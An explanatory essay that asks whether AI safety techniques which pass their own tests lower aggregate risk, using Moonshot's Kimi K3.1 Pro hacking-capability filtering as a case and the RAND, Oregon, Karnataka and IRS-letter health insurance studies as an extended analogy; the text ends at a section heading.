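# Do AI safety techniques that pass their own tests lower overall risk?

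## What does it mean for a safety technique to work?

An AI safety technique is any method meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm. Some techniques act during training, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. Others act after the system is deployed. These include safeguards, which block or limit harmful use, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a crime. Developers and researchers usually judge a technique by its own test, such as comparing the share of harmful requests a model answers before and after the change. Aggregate risk is the expected harm from all AI systems and all their users together over a stated period, such as a year. Whether techniques that pass their own tests also lower aggregate risk is a separate question, and there is far less evidence on it.

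### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight language model, which means that Moonshot publishes its parameters (the "weights") and anyone can run and alter it. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the later stage of training, which here consisted largely of practice on tasks with rewards for success. The model got better at breaking into software as this practice increased, though nobody at Moonshot had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on the launch, reports that Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general training data and to security exercises among the practice tasks.

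Before publishing the weights, Moonshot took the security material out of both places and kept the ordinary coding tasks. It then compared the released model with a version trained with that material left in, a comparison few developers publish. Moonshot built the test itself from recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and it has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more scores on the same test, 33.3% for the old Kimi K3 and 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's Chinese rival DeepSeek.

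The removal worked when judged against the version trained without it, since the released model fails at about a tenth of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. But the additional training had raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3, and the removal reversed about a sixth of that gain. The public therefore ended up with a model more than twice as good at writing attacks as Kimi K3.

Moonshot used a third standard. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, the modest cut looks better than its size suggests. The new model would have beaten DeepSeek's open model on this test at 90.5%, but it scores lower than DeepSeek's at 81%, so an attacker who picks an open model by this score alone gains nothing from Moonshot's release. But the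 weights have been on the public site Hugging Face since early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot cannot recall them, and anyone with the skill and computing power can try to train the missing material back in.

### Three claims

People who say that a safety technique works may be making any of three claims, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

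- **The test claim:** the technique changes the result of a test set up to examine it.
- **The counterfactual claim:** aggregate risk is lower than it would have been in a world without the technique.
- **The trend claim:** aggregate risk is falling over time.

Moonshot's figures directly support the test claim, since the two versions differ in little besides the removal. They do not settle the counterfactual claim, because that depends on what Moonshot would have done without the technique. If it would have published the full-strength model, the removal reduced the attacking skill available to the public. If it would have kept the weights private, there would be no open K3.1 Pro without the removal. The first is likelier because Moonshot had made K3 an open-weight model too, though nobody outside the company can be sure. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations inspect their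 own software, including old systems that get little attention, but a model that is worse at finding flaws is presumably less useful for this.

The hacking scores are not evidence that the danger is shrinking. Kimi K3 had come out only in July 2026, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes for AI testing. Within about three months, the score of Moonshot's best open model rose from 33% to 81%. Greater hacking ability need not mean more harm, since defenders repair software and use the same models.

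A safety technique can also reduce risk despite a weak test result. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes this case for AI systems that check human work in dangerous settings. It argues that the worst failures there are silent omissions by tired or inattentive people, so an imperfect checker that never tires may still add a good deal of safety. Suppose an inspector misses one fault in ten and an AI checker misses four in ten. If they miss faults independently, only four faults in a hundred get past both, compared with ten in a hundred for the inspector alone.

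### Aggregate risk as a sum

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. To get from one possible harm to all of AI, one further quantity is necessary: how much people use each system. Aggregate risk over a period is then

R = Σᵢ Nᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

where i runs over AI systems, Nᵢ is the number of uses of system i during the period, pᵢ is the chance that a single use leads to harm, and sᵢ is the average severity of the harm when it happens, in some common unit such as dollars or deaths. A "use" can be a question to a chatbot or a week-long run by an agent that nobody is watching. Where one system serves very different people, say students and professional criminals, each group needs its own line in the sum.

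R is an expected value, so it can be high even in a year without accidents. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a million people adds a thousand expected deaths to R, even though the accident most probably won't happen that year.

A safety test typically provides evidence about pᵢ for a single system, and often about only part of pᵢ. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% mainly or solely report the share of cases in which a model passes or fails. That share doesn't account for how much the model is used or how severe the harm is. To show the effect of these factors, the paper estimates the cost of copyright claims against a company that offers OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On a standard test, the model failed on 0.6% of the copyright requests. About 1% of real queries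 were of the relevant adversarial kind, about 0.2% of infringements led to litigation, a medium-sized platform handled about 3.6 million queries a year, and damages averaged around $31,600. Multiplying these figures gives an expected cost of roughly $10,000 a year. On a platform with a million daily users, the same 0.6% failure rate implies a cost at least a hundred times as high.

Yu and colleagues also compared how chatbots respond to American teenagers in conversations about suicide attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model because far more teenagers use it. It has about 46,200 of these conversations a month, compared with 2,300 for the Anthropic model. These figures are estimates of exposure based on survey data and assumptions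 about use, not counts of injured people. Even so, they show that a failure rate alone is not enough to judge total potential harm.

In the simplest case, a technique lowers the chance of harm per use by Δp and nothing else changes. The formula then gives a fall in aggregate risk of Nᵢ × Δp × sᵢ. The same test result therefore means twenty times the reduction in risk in a system used twenty times as much. But this depends heavily on nothing else changing, as an invented example shows.

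A hypothetical system, whose harms are all equally severe, is used a million times in its first year, and one use in ten thousand does harm. The next year, its developer adopts a technique that halves the chance of harm per use, and use triples.

| | Uses | Chance of harm per use | Expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Second year, with the technique | 3,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 150 |
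| Second year, without it | 3,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 |

Harm rises from 100 to 150, so the trend claim is false, but the counterfactual claim is true because harm would have tripled to 300 without the technique. A critic who points to the rising total and a developer who points to the 150 harms avoided are both reading the table correctly. The technique would have had to cut the chance of harm by two thirds to keep the total flat while use tripled.

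The last row is the least certain because nobody observes it. It assumes that use would have tripled even without the technique. Some customers may have come only because the system had become safer, and without the technique use might have grown to just 1.4 million. Expected harm would then have been 140, so the technique would have raised the total by ten despite succeeding on its test. (A full comparison would also include harm from whatever those customers would have used instead.) The recorded harms would be the same in either case, 100 in the first year and 150 in the second. In general, a technique that halves the harm per use lowers the system's total as long as it less than doubles use.

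A fall in total harm is no easier to interpret. If people use a system less, it causes less harm, and a useless technique adopted in the same month will seem to have caused the decline.

### Efficacy, effectiveness and the size of an effect

Health researchers have long distinguished between efficacy and effectiveness. Efficacy is how much a technique changes the measured outcome in a test designed to examine it. Effectiveness is how much it changes outcomes in ordinary use, where everyone is free to react. *Tempering implementation optimism* (Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) phrases these as the questions "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?" The terms owe much to Brian Flay's 1986 paper on health promotion, which drew its examples from anti-smoking programmes. According to *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention*, Flay credited the distinction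 to the physician Archie Cochrane, who had used "effectiveness" for what Flay called efficacy.

Nilsen and colleagues give practical reasons why efficacy and effectiveness differ. Trials tend to enrol selected, motivated participants and to take place in well-equipped centres under close supervision. Ordinary clinics have less time, unevenly trained staff and patients with several illnesses at once. *When Pills Get a Pass and Lifestyle Treatments Don't* calls the health benefit lost between trial and clinic the "implementation gap". Something similar could happen in AI if a customer turns a filter down because it annoys people, or if an attacker has months to spare and tries more than the prompts in the test. Moonshot's 9.5 points measure efficacy, whereas effectiveness would be the change in actual break-ins, given that attackers can retrain the model or download DeepSeek's instead.

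Efficacy tests are still necessary. A technique that does nothing under the best conditions is unlikely to help under worse ones. When a technique shows no benefit in ordinary use, researchers need an earlier efficacy test to determine whether it never worked or worked only under test conditions.

Most efficacy tests in medicine and AI also rely on a surrogate endpoint, which researchers measure in place of the outcome that matters. For example, they measure blood pressure instead of deaths from heart disease, or a hacking score instead of damage from cyberattacks. Researchers often don't know how much the outcome changes when the surrogate does. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score, which grades how offensive a model's language is, falling from 0.48 to 0.23. The score has roughly halved, but nobody has established that users' exposure to harm has also halved.

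A technique's marginal effect can also differ from its average effect. The marginal effect is the effect of adding a little more of something, and the average effect is the total effect divided by the number of units. Imagine a thousand harmful requests and a filter that stops 90% of them, leaving 100. A second filter that does equally well in its own test, and has unrelated blind spots, stops 90 of those 100. Together the filters stop 990 requests, an average of 495 each, but the marginal effect of the second is only 90. Someone who measured only the effect of adding the second filter might conclude that filters do little, or might add a third if they knew only the average, expecting it to stop another 495 requests when ten remain. Moonshot's comparison measures the marginal effect of removing the data, on top of everything else in the model's training, and not the combined effect of all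 of Moonshot's safety work.

These distinctions matter most to people deciding whether to fund, adopt or require a safety technique. A foundation that funds safety research wants the largest reduction in aggregate risk for its money, but it can't rank its options by test score if the techniques apply to systems with very different amounts of use. A company that adopts a technique gives up money, speed or customers, and wants to know whether the technique reduces harm or only improves a score. A government that requires a technique imposes those losses on every company, including those whose customers may leave for a less careful competitor. All of them can also make the opposite mistake and drop a useful technique because harm kept rising after they adopted it.

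Medicine is the best-studied parallel. A vast number of trials have tested single treatments, and a few studies, most famously the RAND health insurance experiment, have tried to measure how more care affects people's overall health.

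## What did the RAND health insurance experiment find?

In the early 1970s, American politicians were debating whether the benefits of free medical care for everyone would justify its cost. The evidence was poor because earlier studies compared people who had picked their own insurance. As Gruber (2006) explains in *The Role of Consumer Copayments for Health Care*, sicker people probably pick more generous plans, so generous insurance can look as if it makes people ill. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institution in California, avoided this problem by assigning people to plans at random. The federal government paid for the experiment, which cost roughly $295 million in 2011 dollars.

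### The design

RAND recruited 2,750 families, with more than 7,700 members, at six sites: Dayton in Ohio, Seattle in Washington, Fitchburg and Franklin County in Massachusetts, and Charleston and Georgetown County in South Carolina. Nobody was over 61 at enrolment, so nobody would reach 65, the age for Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, before the experiment ended. RAND also excluded the richest 3% of the population, military families and people living in institutions.

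Brook, Keeler and colleagues (2006) describe the plans in *The Health Insurance Experiment*. Some families got all their care free. Others had cost-sharing plans, under which they paid 25%, 50% or 95% of each bill until they reached a yearly cap. The cap was 5, 10 or 15% of family income, up to a maximum of $1,000 (about $3,000 in 2005 dollars). Another group, in Seattle, got free care from a prepaid group practice, which receives a fixed fee per member instead of charging for each service. Under another cost-sharing plan, hospital care was free and patients paid most of their other bills, up to $150 a person.

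Families stayed in their plan for three or five years. RAND acted as their insurer, so it saw their claims. It also compensated families whose old insurance had protected them better than the new plan. Everyone who stayed to the end had a medical examination. A random 60% also had one at the start, which let the researchers check whether the examination itself affected people's health.

Sources give different dates for the experiment, depending on what they are dating. The 2006 summary by Brook and colleagues says RAND conducted it from 1971 to 1982, which presumably includes the planning, but a note in the same document says work began in 1973. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Benefit Design in Health Care Reform* (1993), a review for the US Congress, says the experiment was in the field from November 1974 to January 1982. A RAND anniversary page says fieldwork began in 1976, which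 is hard to reconcile with families enrolling in 1974 unless it refers to the sites that joined later.

The number of participants varies too. About 5,800 people in 2,000 families were in the plans where doctors charged for each service, and most of the published results cover only them.

### More care, much the same health

People who had to pay for care used less of it. In the main paper on health, Brook, Ware and Rogers (1983) studied 3,958 people aged 14 to 61 who had no disability that kept them from working. Those in the cost-sharing plans made about a third fewer visits to doctors than those with free care, and went into hospital about a third less often. (The 2006 summary gives a smaller difference for hospital stays, 20%.)

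Nearly all of the difference came from people deciding whether to seek care. Once a patient had gone to a doctor, treating that illness cost about the same in every plan, apparently because the doctor decided what to do next.

The additional care did little for the average person's health. Brook and colleagues found no significant effect on eight measures of health and health habits. Their confidence intervals (the ranges of effects compatible with the data) were narrow enough to rule out all but a minimal effect in either direction, whereas a small or noisy study might have missed even a large benefit. The intervals were wider for some subgroups, so the result is less certain for them.

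Keeler, Sloss and colleagues later looked for effects that the first paper might have missed. Their paper, *Effects of Cost Sharing on Physiological Health, Health Practices, and Worry*, examined 20 more physical measures in 3,565 adults. People with cost sharing did better on 12 of them and significantly worse on only one, near vision. They also tended to report less pain and worry.

The prepaid practice in Seattle had similar results. Its members had 39% fewer hospital admissions than people with free care from doctors who charged for each service, and their health was no different.

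### Where free care helped

In the 1983 paper, free care did improve two health outcomes. People with poor eyesight gained 0.2 of a line on an eye chart. Low-income people with high blood pressure who received free care had a diastolic pressure (the lower number in a reading) 3 mm Hg below that of similar people who paid for part of their care.

Keeler, Brook and colleagues (1985) followed up the second result in *How Free Care Reduced Hypertension in the Health Insurance Experiment*. Free care lowered diastolic blood pressure by an average of 0.8 mm Hg across all participants and 1.9 mm Hg among those with hypertension. Within the hypertensive group, the reduction was 3.5 mm Hg for people with low incomes and 1.1 mm Hg for people with high incomes, though the high-income result was not statistically significant.

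Blood pressure improved in the free plan because people with free care saw doctors more, so doctors found and began treating more of the untreated cases of hypertension. Of the 856 participants with hypertension, 42 never saw a doctor during the study, and only five of those 42 had free care, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. But half of the improvement in the free plan came from a single screening examination at the start, after which RAND told patients' own doctors about any high readings.

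The 2006 summary projects about 10% lower mortality for people with hypertension under free care. Gruber reports that cost sharing raised the predicted odds of death among high-risk people by 14% for those with low incomes and by 6% for those who were better off, though he warns that the findings for the poor and sick were not statistically significant. For the average participant, the predicted risk of dying was the same with or without free care.

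The researchers used blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking to predict the risk of death. They did not compare how many people died in each plan, so even the most serious outcome in the experiment was a surrogate endpoint.

### Which care did people give up?

People who pay for their care might drop the least useful part of it, staying home with a cold but still seeing a doctor about pneumonia. That would explain why they stayed healthy.

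Lohr, Brook and Kamberg (1986) tested this. RAND's doctors grouped more than 80 conditions and symptoms by how much medical care was likely to help. The top group included pneumonia, fractures and diabetes, and the bottom group included headaches, coughs and constipation. The researchers then estimated the share of participants who would get care at least once in a year for something in each group. The figures for adults are below, with percentage reductions calculated from them.

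| How well medical care works for the condition | Free care | Cost sharing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly effective, acute conditions | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Highly effective, acute or chronic | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Highly effective, chronic conditions | 13% | 11% | 15% |
| Quite effective | 23% | 18% | 22% |
| Less effective | 30% | 19% | 37% |
| Rarely effective | 11% | 7% | 36% |
| Rarely effective, or self-care works as well | 39% | 29% | 26% |

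Under cost sharing, people cut care for chronic conditions such as diabetes less than most other care, and less effective kinds of care fell somewhat more overall. But adults cut care for acute conditions that doctors treat very well about as much as care that rarely helps. Lohr and colleagues concluded that cost sharing had equivalent effects on highly effective and rarely effective care.

Hospital records showed a similar pattern. Doctors who reviewed them judged that cost sharing reduced appropriate stays by 22% and inappropriate stays by 27%. Gruber adds that antibiotic use fell equally for bacterial infections, which antibiotics can cure, and for viral ones, which they can't. In emergency care, though, people cut back less on urgent visits, such as those for fractures, than on visits for sprains.

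Cost sharing reduced effective care more for poor children than for those from better-off families. Poor children in cost-sharing plans were only 56% as likely to get effective care as poor children with free care, compared with 85% for children from better-off families. Even so, the researchers found no clear harm to the poor children's health.

These groupings are rough because they classify conditions, not individual visits. Some patients with a treatable infection would have recovered anyway, and a visit for a headache occasionally uncovers something serious. The doctors put chest pain in the bottom group because in the insurance claims it was mostly a label for minor complaints.

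Still, this result makes the experiment puzzling. Under cost sharing, people went without a good deal of care that doctors considered highly effective, yet on average their health seemed no worse. If they had given up only useless care, this would be easy to explain and would cast no doubt on whether effective treatments improve a population's health. Lohr and colleagues suggested that harm from unnecessary care might have cancelled the benefits of the rest, which is one of several possible explanations.

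### How far can the results be trusted?

Random assignment makes groups comparable only if people accept the plan they draw and then stay in it. Many did not. Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2012) went back to the original data in *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later* and found large differences between the plans:

| Plan | Refused to enrol | Left early | Refused or left |
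|---|---|---|---|
| Free care | 6% | 5% | 12% |
| 25% of bills | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 50% of bills | 17% | 4% | 21% |
| 95% of bills | 24% | 17% | 37% |

(The figures leave out Dayton, where the records of refusals no longer exist. The share who left early appears to be a share of those who enrolled, not of everyone offered the plan, so the first two columns do not add up to the third.)

The direction of this bias is unclear. Families who expected large medical bills had the most to lose from a 95% plan, and RAND's compensation did not rise with a family's expected bills. If those families turned the plan down, the people left in it were unusually healthy, and the experiment would exaggerate how much cost sharing reduces the use of care. If it was healthy families who didn't think the paperwork was worth the trouble, the experiment would understate the effect. Among the people who finished,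 the groups differed in how often they had seen a doctor in the year before the experiment.

A second problem was that RAND measured spending from insurance claims, and people who would get back only 5% of a bill had little reason to submit it. An earlier RAND check found that people with free care failed to claim for 4% of their spending outside hospital, compared with 12% for people in the 95% plan.

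Aron-Dine and colleagues corrected for the missing claims and then tested how much bias refusal and dropout could have caused. They excluded the highest-spending 28% of people in the free plan, to match the participation rate of the 95% plan. This test is deliberately harsh because it assumes that everyone missing from the 95% plan would have been among the biggest spenders. On a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few enormous bills from dominating the result, the estimated reduction in spending under the 95% plan shrank from 75% to 49%. So free care almost certainly led people to use more care. However, after the test there was no longer clear evidence of a fall in average dollars spent, originally estimated at 39%, or in hospital spending.

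The reanalysis did not cover health. The publicly available health data are incomplete, and Aron-Dine and colleagues note that the original estimates for health were already less precise than those for spending. But the same uneven participation could have affected the health results. If sicker people avoided the 95% plan, its members would have been healthier from the start, which could hide a benefit of free care. The RAND team had examined dropout and later defended their results against this criticism.

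The cleanest remedy would be to measure the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between everyone offered free care and everyone offered cost sharing, whether or not they accepted. That would require records for the families who refused or left, and Aron-Dine and colleagues knew of none.

### The conflict with clinical trials

While the RAND experiment was running, a large trial showed that treating high blood pressure saves lives. The Hypertension Detection and Follow-up Program Cooperative Group (1979) screened 158,906 people aged 30 to 69 in 14 American communities and enrolled 10,940 with high blood pressure. It randomly assigned half to "stepped care", which was systematic drug treatment in special clinics, and referred the others to their usual doctors. After five years, 6.4% of the stepped-care group had died, compared with 7.7% of the others, a reduction of 17%, or one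 death prevented for about every 77 people treated. A 1982 report from the same group also found fewer strokes, 1.9 per hundred people compared with 2.9.

Patients in the comparison group could also get treatment, so this trial tested a thorough programme against ordinary care. A British trial came closer to testing the drugs alone. The Medical Research Council Working Party (1985) gave 17,354 people with mild hypertension either a drug or a placebo. *Timeline of History of Hypertension Treatment* lists 60 strokes in the treated group and 109 in the placebo group, which was about the same size. Total deaths were nearly equal, at 248 and 253. The drugs prevented strokes, but doctors had to treat 850 people for a year to prevent one stroke.

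In the RAND experiment, free care brought more people with hypertension into treatment and their blood pressure fell, which is consistent with these blood pressure trials. The experiment could not have shown much of an effect on deaths, because even if free care had given all 856 participants with hypertension the full benefit found in the American trial, it would have prevented only about 11 deaths in five years.

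Trials show that many treatments help the patients who need them. In the RAND experiment, people with free care got substantially more treatment, including more of the kinds that doctors rated as highly effective, but the average person's measured health barely changed. These findings conflict only if one assumes that the separate benefits add up to a visible improvement in the health of everyone who gets more care.

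The experiment compared people who used more medical care with people who used less. It had no group that went without care, so it can't show the effect of having none. Every family had insurance, and the Office of Technology Assessment describes the participants as "either well- or very well-insured". A family in the 95% plan paid nothing more for the year once it reached its cap, so the bills for a serious accident or a cancer operation could not ruin it. About 68% of people in that plan used some medical care in a given year, compared with 87% of those with free care.

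The experiment measured a marginal effect, in the sense used earlier for filters. Gruber describes the typical participant as on the flat part of a curve, where more care improves health only slightly. The curve may be very steep at lower levels of care, where people get their first vaccinations or have a broken leg set, but the experiment had no group that received so little care. Its results give no reason to think that people would be as healthy without medicine, or without insurance. They also don't explain why the additional care did so little for the average person when much of it was for conditions doctors know how to treat.

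## Why did medicine look weaker in total than in trials?

In 2024 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, argued in public over whether the insurance experiments cast doubt on medicine. Hanson thinks that the extra care people get when it is cheap does little for their health, and that trials of single treatments make medicine look better than it is. Alexander thinks the treatments mostly work and the experiments were too small to show it. Much of their disagreement is about arithmetic, and several larger studies now provide relevant evidence.

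### Hanson's case

In *Response to Scott Alexander on Medical Effectiveness* (2024), Hanson accepts that some medicine works, quoting his earlier book, which credits vaccines, emergency care and obstetrics with saving a great many lives. He asks whether $7,000 of medicine a year makes people healthier than $5,000 does. He answers that this "marginal medicine" typically has a small but not zero effect on health, worth little compared with its cost.

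Which care counts as marginal depends on the study. In an experiment that varies the price, marginal care is the care people choose at the low price but not at the high one, as Hanson explains in *Second Response to Alexander on Medicine*. He infers that if people's health is the same at both prices, this care must contain helpful and harmful treatments in roughly equal amounts. This fits the RAND finding that cost sharing reduced highly effective and rarely effective care alike.

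But thousands of trials have found that particular treatments help. Hanson distrusts them because of selective publication. Journals prefer striking results, so trials that find nothing tend to go unpublished, and a researcher who measures many outcomes can report only the one that worked. Hanson gives more weight to a large insurance experiment because it is too expensive and too public to hide.

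Selective publication happens, but it is a weak reason to dismiss all the trials. Hanson's example is an attempt to repeat 53 findings from leading cancer laboratories, most of which the replicators could not reproduce, but those were laboratory results, not trials in patients. His own standard also favours some trials, such as the American hypertension trial, which was large, counted deaths, and could not have been suppressed. Alexander, in *Response to Hanson On Health Care*, adds that since 2005 the leading medical journals have refused trials that were not registered in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering outcome afterwards. The registration rule does not help with older trials.

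### Alexander's reply

Alexander, in *Contra Hanson On Medical Effectiveness* (2024), begins with survival among people who are already ill. About 20% of heart attack patients died within 30 days in 1995, compared with 12.4% in 2015, even though the later patients were on average 2.7 years older. Cleaner water or higher incomes can't easily explain that drop. Hanson replied that people may be healthier in general and that doctors now catch milder cases, but he also allowed that treatments for heart attacks and cancer may be exceptions to his rule.

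Alexander then points out that RAND measured several things that doctors of the 1970s could do little about. There were no good drugs for smoking or obesity, and doctors rarely prescribed the weak cholesterol drugs of the time. A person with free care might hear four times a year, instead of three, that they should stop smoking and eat better. Any benefit from treating pneumonia was unlikely to show up in those measures.

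Alexander's main argument is that insurance can lower someone's blood pressure only if the person sees a doctor more, the doctor notices the problem and prescribes something, and the drug works. We can't tell which of these steps failed from an experiment that compares only insurance and health. Hanson's conclusion requires that the drug failed, but Alexander thinks the failure usually came earlier.

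### The Oregon lottery

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In 2008 Oregon had money to enrol about 10,000 more adults, and almost 90,000 people signed up for the chance, so the state held a lottery. *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2012) reports that 35,169 people won the right to apply, but only about 30% of them enrolled. Four in ten never returned the application form, and about half of those who did were ineligible, mostly because they earned too much.

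In the first year, insurance raised the chance of a hospital admission by 30% and of an outpatient visit by 35%. People also reported better health. But about two thirds of that improvement appeared very soon after the lottery, before anyone had used more care, so some of it was probably relief at being insured.

*The Oregon Experiment* (Baicker, Taubman and colleagues, 2013) also took blood samples and blood pressure readings, examining 12,229 people around Portland about two years after the lottery. By then, winners were 24.1 percentage points more likely than losers to have had Medicaid. The study estimated that enrolment raised medical spending by 35%, nearly eliminated ruinous medical bills, and cut the rate of depression by about 9 percentage points, from 30%. It found no significant change in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar.

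The blood pressure result looks like a contradiction of RAND, where free care did lower it. The estimates are in fact almost identical. Diastolic pressure fell by 0.81 mm Hg among people who gained Medicaid in Oregon, and by 0.8 among people with free care in RAND. Oregon's confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.65 to a rise of 1.04, so its result did not count as significant. (The comparisons differ, since everyone in RAND had insurance and most of Oregon's losers had none.)

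The Oregon study does rule out some of the larger effects claimed for Medicaid. Earlier studies without random assignment had found that Medicaid lowered diastolic pressure by 6 to 9 mm Hg, and the Oregon researchers said they could reject a drop of more than 2.7. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, objected that the earlier studies covered patients with hypertension, whereas few people in the Oregon sample had high blood pressure. That objection to the 2.7 figure is fair, but the researchers could also reject a drop of more than 3.2 among people with an earlier diagnosis of hypertension.

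An average can also hide a benefit to some people. *The High-benefit Approach* describes a reanalysis that found a subgroup in Oregon whose blood pressure did improve with Medicaid. Researchers would need to confirm this in new data, because searching many subgroups can produce an apparent benefit by chance.

### The Karnataka trial

*Evaluating and Pricing Health Insurance in Lower-Income Countries* (Malani, Kinnan and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment in Karnataka, a state in southern India. It covered 10,879 households (52,292 people) that were too well off to qualify for the government's hospital insurance. The researchers randomly offered this insurance to some households for free, to some at full price, and to others at full price with cash to cover it. The remaining households got no offer. The insurance was taken by 78.7% of households when it was free and 59.9% at full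 price.

The team asked about or measured 82 outcomes after 18 months and again after three and a half years. Out of several hundred estimates, only three were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. On his blog, Overcoming Bias (2021), Hanson had already welcomed an earlier version of the study as stronger evidence than RAND's that more medicine does not improve health.

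But people in Karnataka hardly got more medicine. Hospital care rose by only 10 to 15%, and even that could be chance. The rise of between 74% and 400% in hospital use that Hanson cited in his second response was a rise in how often families paid with the insurance card. Many families didn't know what the card was for or had left it at home, and hospitals often refused it. Most of the increase in card use came through neighbours, apparently because people learned from each other how the insurance worked.

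Hanson himself set aside trials in Nicaragua, Cambodia and Mexico because people there had not used more care, so the trials could not show how medicine affects health. By the same reasoning, the evidence from Karnataka does not support most of the conclusions he draws from it.

In the body of the paper, the average size of the estimates is 11% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people differ on an outcome), and their confidence intervals include larger effects. He also took the study to exclude those larger effects. Malani and colleagues designed the trial to detect a change in hospital stays and warn that the trial may have been too small to detect a change in health.

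### Dilution

When only some of the people in a group receive a treatment, its effect on the group's average is smaller than its effect on them. This is dilution, and Oregon's diabetes results show how severe it can be. Diabetes drugs lower glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, by about one percentage point in people who take them. Medicaid raised the share of people taking such drugs by 5.4 points. Across everyone who gained Medicaid, the expected fall is therefore

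0.054 × 1 = 0.054 points.

But winning the lottery raised enrolment by only 24.1 points, so across all the winners the expected fall is

0.241 × 0.054 = 0.013 points.

The researchers could observe only the difference between winners and losers. To estimate the effect of enrolment, they multiplied that difference by about four, which multiplied its random error by the same amount. Their interval for the effect of Medicaid ran from a fall of 0.09 to a rise of 0.11, which includes both the predicted fall of 0.054 and zero. Even if the drugs worked as well as the trials suggest, the experiment would most likely not have detected the effect.

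The Incidental Economist's *More Medicaid study power calculations (our rejected NEJM letter)* makes the general point that Oregon was less precise than its size suggests because so many people's enrolment didn't match their assigned group. The information in such a study is proportional to the square of the difference in enrolment between the groups. For measuring what Medicaid does to those who get it, 12,229 people with a 24.1-point difference provide about as much information as 700 people in a trial where everyone does as assigned.

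### How many people would be enough?

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means missing a real effect of that size one time in five. A simple formula gives the number of people a study needs to detect an effect on deaths.

Suppose a share p of the comparison group dies during the study, and the programme reduces deaths by a proportion r. The expected difference between the groups is p × r. With n people in each group, and deaths rare, chance moves the measured difference up or down by a typical amount (the standard error) of √(2p/n). To have an 80% chance of passing the usual 5% test of significance, the expected difference must be about 2.8 times that amount. Solving for n gives

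n ≈ 16/(p·r²).

Because r is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people. In the Medicaid data described below, about 5% of low-income adults died over 12 years, or roughly 0.4% a year. If insurance reduces deaths by 21% among those who gain it, a one-year study needs these numbers:

| Additional people who enrol | Fall in deaths across the whole group | People needed in each group |
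|---|---|---|
| All of them | 21% | 91,000 |
| 24 in 100, as in Oregon | 5% | 1.6 million |
| 12 in 100 | 2.5% | 6.4 million |

Following people for longer helps, because more of them die and p rises. But the whole Oregon waiting list had fewer than 90,000 names, so an effect on deaths that most people would consider enormous could have gone undetected in the lottery.

### A letter to 3.9 million taxpayers

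The next experiment was large enough to detect an effect on deaths. In 2017 the American tax authority planned to send letters urging 4.5 million households that had paid a fine for lacking health insurance to buy some. The budget covered only 3.9 million letters, and the authority chose at random which households got none. Goldin, Lurie and McCubbin (2021) compared the two groups and found that the letters raised coverage by little more than one percentage point. Yet among previously uninsured people aged 45 to 64, the death rate over two years was 0.06 percentage points lower in the group that got letters, or one fewer death for every 1,648 people. If the letters had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred.

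Hanson objected to the choice of ages. The paper tested five other age ranges, with corresponding probabilities between 4% and 32%, so the headline result seemed to him a favourable pick. He also found the effect too big to believe. The paper's preferred estimate was a cut in deaths of about 10% for each month of insurance. Compounded over two years, that would make uninsured people 13 times as likely to die as insured ones.

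Goldin answered in an email that Alexander published in *Highlights From The Comments On Hanson And Health Care*. His team had chosen ages 45 to 64 to maximise statistical power, because younger people rarely die and the letters persuaded fewer of them to get insurance. He cautioned against multiplying the monthly figure over two years, because the first months of insurance may do more than later ones. He considered the study strong evidence that insurance lowers mortality but weak evidence about how much. He also pointed to patterns that chance would not usually produce. Death rates in the two groups were the same before the letters went out and diverged afterwards, and the letters made no difference to people who were already insured.

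Another critic, who writes as Cremieux, raised a subtler problem called Lindley's paradox. In a very large study, a real effect should often produce overwhelming evidence, so a result that is barely statistically significant may be more likely if there is no effect than if there is one. Goldin replied that this study had less statistical power than its size suggested, because deaths are rare and few people changed their coverage.

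He is right about the statistical power, but that weakens the study too. If insurance cuts deaths by 21% and the letters added about 1.5% to the time people spent insured, the letters should have reduced deaths by about 0.3%. The paper's figures imply a two-year death rate of roughly 1.7%, so by the formula the study would need about 100 million people in each group to detect that effect. The reported fall in deaths is more than ten times the expected 0.3%. Unless the letters reached people for whom the first few months of cover were unusually valuable, much of that fall must have been luck. Random assignment protects the study against bias but not against luck, so the result is only modest evidence that insurance saves lives.

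### The Medicaid expansions

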